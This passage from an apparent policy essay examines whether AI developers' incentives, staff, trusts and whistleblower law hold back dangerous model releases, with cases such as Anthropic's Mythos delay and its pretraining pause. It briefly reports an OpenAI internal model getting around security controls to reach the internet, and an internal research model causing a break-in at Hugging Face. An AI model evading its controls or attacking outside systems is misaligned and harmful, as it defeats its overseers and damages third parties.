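The American system doesn't yet do that very well. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, quotes a source who summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", which leaves companies guessing at the limit they are supposed to adjust to. The same report notes that the framework has no public standard for reporting incidents, so officials may never hear about near misses that they should respond to. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Conner adds that a president could use such vague powers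 to favour friendly companies, and wants Congress to require disclosure and review by the courts.

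## Can safety-minded staff hold back a release?

A developer's staff usually learn of a danger before regulators do, and many of them took the job because they were worried about AI. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the final say on a release, alone or with one other officer. Other staff can hold back a release only by persuading those executives or by making it more damaging to the company.

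### Tests against a deadline

Staff who test a model have some influence because executives need their results. A written warning is also awkward to ignore, since a victim's lawyer could later use it to show that the company knew of the danger. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 so that staff could run more safety tests, and the company released it in August.

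Testers rarely set the launch date, however. The single week of GPT-4o testing criticized in the Raine family's lawsuit was already in dispute in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The complaint was that a week gave testers little chance of finding a serious danger. Nobody claimed that they had found one and executives had ignored it.

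In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true, but a shorter schedule still leaves less time to investigate a surprising result.

Formal sign-off gives a few employees more power, notably Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision on releases. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had as much to gain from a successful launch as almost anyone. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic also promised to let staff report breaches to this officer anonymously. Such a channel helps when somebody breaks a rule, but is less useful when a release that follows every rule is still dangerous.

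A right to pause also means little if the company can't afford to use it. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an operating margin of 11 percent. Its costs for the quarter were therefore about $15 billion, so it could lose three months of revenue and keep most of its cash. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can hardly pay for unless its sales keep growing.

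### When nearly everyone threatened to leave

Employees who lose an argument over a release can threaten to resign. Suppose publishing a model's weights would earn a company an extra $500 million, and each researcher who left in protest would cost it $10 million in lost work and recruitment. The company would hold back only if it expected more than 50 researchers to leave. One resignation would offset only 2 percent of the gain, so each researcher has reason to wait until others commit to resigning.

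OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, but they did it to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back four days after he was fired, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

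Money was one likely motive, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that explained very little may have mattered just as much. The crisis is poor evidence about attempts to stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. But it does show that a board with an undisputed legal right to fire the chief executive couldn't enforce its decision once staff and investors opposed it.

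In 2018, Google's employees pushed the company to be more cautious. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so the company gave up far less than it would by withholding its best model.

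### Warnings on the way out

Staff who criticize a company publicly when they resign can embarrass it more than those who leave quietly. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed and said the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

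That spring's departures had a clearer effect on OpenAI's employment terms. People who left risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he thought refusing might cost him about $1.7 million. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

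More warnings followed in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of releasing a particular model unsafely. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its tests of advertising in ChatGPT, which were already running when she explained her decision in the New York Times.

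The most widely read warning came on 8 September from Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development in response. Neither company commented immediately.

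Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him openly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Many messages followed inside the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Senior staff at Anthropic can evidently contradict their employer in public, which is unusual in any industry. That freedom gives outsiders useful information, but it doesn't give staff a vote on whether to release a model.

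It is hard to tell whether Coxon changed anything at Anthropic. Ten weeks later, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A spokesperson answered the critics by saying that Anthropic wants a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful (Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). At the end of November, Anthropic delayed a training run and disclosed that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Public criticism may have contributed, though Amodei said only that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

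Former employees who issue public warnings usually have to keep trade secrets, so they describe a company's culture or a race between developers in general terms, and the company can reply just as generally. They also lose access to internal information, so someone who resigned in September can't know what the tests of a November model found. If the company has already published the model's weights, even a specific and convincing warning comes too late to stop the release.

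### Shares, exits and loyalty

Most employees who worry about a release also own part of the company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company's stock awards for that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic's public offering made some of its staff multimillionaires and billionaires.

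A researcher with $5 million in shares would gain $200,000 from a release that raised the company's value by 4 percent. If the release also had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that made the shares worthless, the researcher's expected loss would be about $50,000. They would therefore have a financial reason to want the release, even if the disaster would also cost strangers a trillion dollars. Shares can't correct the company's incentives, because they give employees the same incentives on a smaller scale. Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the temptation, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more.

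Some employees leave even when staying would earn them a lot of money. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon told Axios he had resigned two months before his shares vested. Like Kokotajlo, he was more believable because speaking out cost him money. But a company can't count on employees being willing to give up a fortune to give a warning.

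When worried employees leave, a company's staff becomes selected for optimism, as its leaders already are. If the ten most worried members of a forty-person safety team resign, the other thirty will probably accept the next release more readily than the full team would have, and people who share the leavers' fears may never apply. Growth can weaken a cautious culture even if nobody leaves. Anthropic began as a small group drawn largely from AI safety research and now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

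Staff who leave often strengthen a competitor. Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever started his own company. Employers therefore have more reason to fear a threat to leave, but a walkout meant to slow AI development can also create a new competitor.

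People who stay may believe that their employer is the safest. If so, holding back its model would seem to let a less safe company take the lead, which is the "saviour premium" from Tan's model applied to a single employee. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Nolan, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

### What a trust or a foundation can block

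Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up bodies that are supposed to defend their missions against commercial pressure. If these bodies could stop a release, a worried employee could bring them evidence and wouldn't need to make threats.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the board | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and removes every director |
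| Power over a single release | Must approve the risk report in special cases | Its safety committee can halt any release |
| Financial interest | Trustees own no shares | Owns 26 percent of the company |
| Publicly known to have stopped a release | No | No |

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Because OpenAI made this promise to a state official, it would be harder to drop than an internal policy. The committee also has technical expertise, as its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. He sits only on the Foundation's board, which Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined in September 2026.

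Most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement is better than earlier proposals but says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried, a harsher critic quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that the directors face no more real constraint than they did in 2023, and points out that Altman selected the current board. Fried's paper concludes that guardians of this kind have hurt investors and damaged the mission they were meant to protect.

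Accounts differ on how much power Anthropic's trust has. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can override the company on safety, including by delaying or stopping a release. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer even to the board about a dangerous model.

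The documents suggest that the trust's influence is mostly indirect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's shares let it elect and remove a majority of directors but not vote on general shareholder matters. Its only direct veto is over risky releases that Anthropic justifies mainly by arguing that its model adds little danger. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The veto and the review powers both come from Anthropic's own policy, which the company has revised several times this year.

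To stop any other release against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees had chosen directors for only three of their four board seats by early October, shortly before the offering. The other three directors were Daniela Amodei, an investors' representative and Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could have broken a tie over a release.

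The trustees are financially independent, but the company can still offer them jobs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. By late October the four trustees were a global health leader, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could learn a lot from Anthropic's researchers, but they may find it hard to judge a technical dispute between those researchers and the chief executive.

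Anthropic's employees also have a formal role in this structure, because they receive a special class of shares that can vote on a few limited questions. The company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The staff could therefore protect the trust by refusing to join the founders against it, or help defeat it, as OpenAI's staff helped defeat their board.

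Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust agreement in court. According to Sharma, they need to have held a tenth of the relevant voting shares for at least a year. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, a tenth of the whole company would cost about $175 billion. The threshold excludes some shares, so the required stake would cost less, but very few investors could afford it.

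A board also can't block a release it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. All of these bodies therefore depend on staff willing to tell them when something is wrong.

### Taking it to the government

California's SB 53 has protected some safety-minded staff since January 2026. A large developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The company must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly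 updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to its directors at least once a quarter.

The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, as Coxon did. And since SB 53 gives officials no power to ban a model just because it is dangerous, even an accurate report might not delay the release at all.

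A report has more force under European law, which lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale in Europe or order the company to withdraw it. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office already had an anonymous channel for them. The rules also protect some public disclosures, for instance when the danger is imminent. However, a researcher in San Francisco may not be able to rely on these protections against an American employer.

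Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, American securities law also bars it from retaliating against employees who report that it has deceived its shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly and a tester knew this was false, the tester could report it as possible fraud. But if Anthropic disclosed the danger honestly and released the model anyway, neither its shareholders nor the tester would have grounds for complaint under that law.

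## What do recent release decisions show?

Since 2025, developers have held back several models and released others quickly. These decisions show how companies behave when money is at stake, but a company can hold back a model for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### When does holding back count as evidence?

Delaying or withdrawing a model is evidence that a developer's own stakes give it enough reason to be cautious only if the developer lost something by doing so, was not forced to, and would not have done so for profit alone. OpenAI's two-week hold on GPT-5.6 in June 2026 fails this test because the government had asked for it. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month also fails because it followed a government order.

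This section excludes delays that pay for themselves, even though profit is one of the developer's own stakes, because hardly anyone doubts that a company will be careful when care is profitable. The dispute is about models that are profitable to release but dangerous to other people. Suppose waiting costs a company $500 million in sales but protects $600 million of future business. A company that cared only about money would wait, but only until waiting became unprofitable. If waiting protects only $300 million and the company waits anyway, it has given up $200 million for some other reason, such as fear of a catastrophe or concern for strangers.

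Even a costly, voluntary delay can be too short. To judge whether it was, we also need an estimate of how long the developer should have waited.

### Four months with Mythos

In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic's business. One was to delay Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had its first models of that class in February but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

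On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could look for flaws in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

There is fairly good evidence that the Mythos delay was voluntary and cost Anthropic money. Anthropic could have sold the very capable model more widely, and the government's order came only after the general release. A commercial motive is harder to rule out. A summary of an analysis by the technology writer Ben Thompson, *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), lists several. Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone, it may have wanted to stop Chinese companies from training copies on the model's answers, and it was concentrating on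 large business customers. About 50 organisations got access, at five times the price of Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, the delay cost it less than Amodei suggests.

The timing of the general release has several possible explanations. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive who credited better safeguards. But the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, when a strong new product would have been especially welcome. Anthropic may also have had more chips by then.

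Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions cost the company a lot and doesn't suspect a scheme behind any of them. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public couldn't easily see. The Mythos delay is still the best example of restraint in this period, because the model was valuable and clearly dangerous if misused.

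A chip shortage is a less likely explanation for another item on Amodei's list, the biology safeguards on Anthropic's models. The models refuse so many biology questions that, by his account, biologists joke about it and rivals use it as a selling point. Anthropic presumably keeps losing some customers because of the safeguards. But they also protect it from lawsuits and from the disgrace of helping a terrorist, so Anthropic may have a commercial motive here too.

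### Did defenders get enough time?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a developer should let defenders use a new model before attackers can get it. In this calculation, the developer first chooses how long to wait. Each week, attackers then try to find a software flaw and turn it into a working attack, while defenders try to find the same flaw and write, test and send out a patch. Users take about nine more weeks to install the patch, and attackers can keep doing damage until they do. Once the patch is out, attackers can also work backwards from it to find the flaw.

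For Mythos, Landolt and colleagues put the chance of success in any one week at 31 percent for finding a flaw, 26 percent for building an attack, 31 percent for writing a repair and 37 percent for testing it. A step with a 25 percent chance each week takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring attacks built from published repairs, gives these average times:

| Who has Mythos | Defenders send out a repair | Attackers have a working attack |
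|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If everyone gets Mythos, attackers and defenders both become faster, but the attackers' lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. Defenders finish first only if they alone have the model. Withholding it from both sides doesn't help defenders. These are arguments against both keeping a model secret and releasing it to everyone at once.

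To allow for uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues drew new success rates 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Giving defenders early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, with the highest share for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. For that step, the best wait was typically 12 weeks if attackers and defenders were fighting over one flaw. In the main calculation, with two flaws, it was 24 weeks, which reduced the share of weeks in which attackers struck from 34 to 27 percent.

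Anthropic did roughly what this analysis recommends, but for less time. If its partners got Mythos on the day it announced Project Glasswing, they had nine weeks before the general release on 9 June. That is the low end of the 9 to 15 weeks that Landolt and colleagues consider plausible for one flaw, and well under half of the 24 weeks for two. Even so, Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

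The comparison is rough. The success rates are estimates made from test results by five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what a delay costs a developer, so they chose a figure at which the decision wasn't trivial. They treat defenders as a single group, but most hospitals and small software companies weren't among Anthropic's partners.

The calculation also assumes that attackers can't get an equivalent model from anyone else while the developer waits. Commey allowed for such substitutes, included open weights among the options, and found that giving defenders early access was the best option in less than a third of cases. A 168-day wait from 7 April would have ended on 22 September. In October Anthropic said that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, so a much longer wait might have achieved little.

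*The Oracle's Gambit* is more useful for judging how long a developer should wait than for predicting how long it will, because the paper's formula counts the defenders' welfare in full and subtracts only the developer's own cost of delay. With a 24-week wait, defenders gain 3.48 units and the developer's cost is 1.2. A developer that counted only 5 percent of the defenders' gain, as in the earlier example, would value it at 0.17, so it would rather release the model immediately than wait 24 weeks. It would have to count about 34 percent of the gain to prefer the 24-week wait to immediate release. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's private costs may lead it to choose too short a wait.

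### Delayed release and delayed training

On 30 November 2026 Amodei described two separate delays. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for a future model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

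The pause on releases is closer to the Mythos delay. Amodei says it pushed back some launches and was costly, but he didn't say how many models were delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't estimate the cost. No law required the pause, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to want better filters, because another government order like the one in June, which Anthropic blamed on a method of bypassing its safeguards, could be very expensive.

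The training delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if safety hasn't improved enough by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. No incident prompted the delay, but others besides its former staff were also pressing Anthropic. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The Democrats had also won a midterm election in which AI was a major issue, and their House leader had promised to make regulation a priority.

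Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that price, the company was worth roughly $260 billion more than at the previous close. Six weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue would have been only about $8 billion, and the delay cost it less than that.

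One day's share price is a poor measure of a single decision. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the shares had been volatile and had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Amodei couldn't have known how investors would react when he decided to delay the training run. But it is hard to argue that the delay was a large financial sacrifice when shareholders ended the day so much richer. Investors either thought the delay would cost little or expected a careful company to earn more.

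Amodei's strategy relies on caution often benefiting the developer. In September he warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and he wants Anthropic to start a race to the top instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's description of how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. If this account is right, a developer can gain staff and customers by being careful, which supports the hope that self-interest will be enough. But then many of Anthropic's safety decisions don't show what the company would do if caution brought no such reward.

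The training delay may also do little to postpone the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a longer delay from Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days. It estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

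A short delay can still be valuable if Anthropic uses it, for example, to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights or to train the model to be more reliable. Those benefits don't depend on how long the delay postpones the danger. But the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at the new speed would have produced about 77 percent more progress than a year at the old one. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the new proposals he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

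A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished one training run and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on safety research, and then race on. If so, Anthropic could pause sincerely and still be trying to win the race.

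OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say such delays hurt them competitively. OpenAI's decision somewhat supports Rohin Shah's expectation that developers will respond to warning signs, although this warning came from inside the company and was hard to ignore.

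An unreleased model can also harm people outside the company. Commey notes that OpenAI's own investigation identified one of its internal research models as the main cause of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Delaying a public release doesn't reduce this risk unless the company also restricts the model internally. Amodei says Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one recent model while it improved its monitoring.

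### Two open-weight releases

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 and released it about three weeks later than planned. As part of its testing, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. OpenAI reported that even this version was less capable than o3, a closed model it already sold.

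The three-week delay was a sensible precaution before an irreversible step, but it postponed very little revenue. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and earned its money from stronger closed models, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later. A scandal over the free model, however, could have damaged the whole business. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would delay its best product for as long, especially with a rival about to launch.

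Moonshot looks much less cautious. It published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, eleven days after making the hosted version available to anyone, so the delay didn't give defenders early access. At most, it gave Moonshot a short time to notice problems before giving up control of the model.

The time between announcing a model and publishing it is a poor measure of caution, however, because a company can test the model before announcing it. Of the five open-weight releases that Commey compares, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced, and only GPT-2 took longer than Kimi K3. Yet OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss for safety tests. The dates alone therefore don't show how carefully Moonshot examined K3.

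A quick release is evidence of poor incentives only if the model was dangerous and waiting would have reduced the danger. K3 was far behind the top American models at hacking, and few criminals have the hardware to run it, so publishing it quickly may have been reasonable. But Moonshot would have done the same if it cared only about winning users, so the decision doesn't show what it would do with a more dangerous model.

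Moonshot's later decision to weaken the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro is more informative. The change presumably also makes the model less useful to honest security researchers, and because the model is free to download, Moonshot can't recover that loss by selling them a safer version. But we don't know whether Chinese officials asked for the change, and the company may also have wanted to avoid restrictions abroad.

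### If a rival releases first

Written safety policies could show in advance how a company will behave under competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

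These conditions are stricter than a general right to follow competitors. A rival must have released something, so OpenAI can't lower its safeguards merely because it expects a release. But a promise to be more careful than a rival requires little if the rival has no safeguards.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Calvin complained that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2026, drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company can now argue instead that its model adds little to the industry's risk.

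The reasoning behind these clauses can be sound. Suppose criminals want to carry out 100 attacks, and a rival's model without safeguards already makes 90 of them possible. A company that removes its own safeguards adds at most 10. But if the rival's model is somewhat weaker and makes only 50 possible, removing the safeguards could add 50. The company itself has to judge which case applies, and it earns more if it decides the two models are similar.

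Such clauses also reduce what we can learn from a delay. A company that is careful while ahead may behave differently once a rival catches up. Anthropic was ahead when it held back Mythos, and Calvin's list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

### Arguments that match the business

The companies' public positions on open weights mostly follow from how they make money. Meta has argued that customers can adapt its Llama models, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. It reported that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Commey notes that Meta openly acknowledged benefiting when many people build on its models. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, favours rules that become stricter as models become more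 capable, and the strictest would be hardest for open-weight developers to meet. OpenAI sells access to its best models and gives away weaker ones, and it defends both practices.

None of this makes the arguments wrong. Hugging Face did need a model it could run itself, and nobody can monitor a downloaded copy. But when a company recommends the policy that suits its business, we learn little, because we could have predicted the recommendation. A company is more believable when it argues against its own interest. Anthropic did so when it asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, and Amodei opposes letting compliance with AI laws protect companies from lawsuits.

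### What the companies choose to disclose

Nearly all the evidence for restraint comes from two companies, and they supplied most of it themselves. Amodei chose the nine decisions on his list, and Calvin answered the same question with nine others, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that those two were ordinary business. Neither list is a fair sample of what Anthropic decided during the year.

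Companies have good reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible and to say nothing about a warning they overruled. Some restraint probably also goes unreported, because a developer that abandons a dangerous model may not want to advertise what the model could do or admit that the money was wasted. The public record could therefore make developers look either more or less careful than they are.

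We also can't learn much about rare mistakes from a handful of cases. A developer that wrongly releases one in ten dangerous models has a 53 percent chance of correctly holding back six in a row. Its record would then look the same as that of a developer that never makes this mistake. A good outcome doesn't prove that a release was prudent either, because a company can take a serious risk and get lucky.

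Independent observers inside the companies could see more. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have, and METR has also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. These observers may learn of decisions that Anthropic would never have announced. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide can decide not to.
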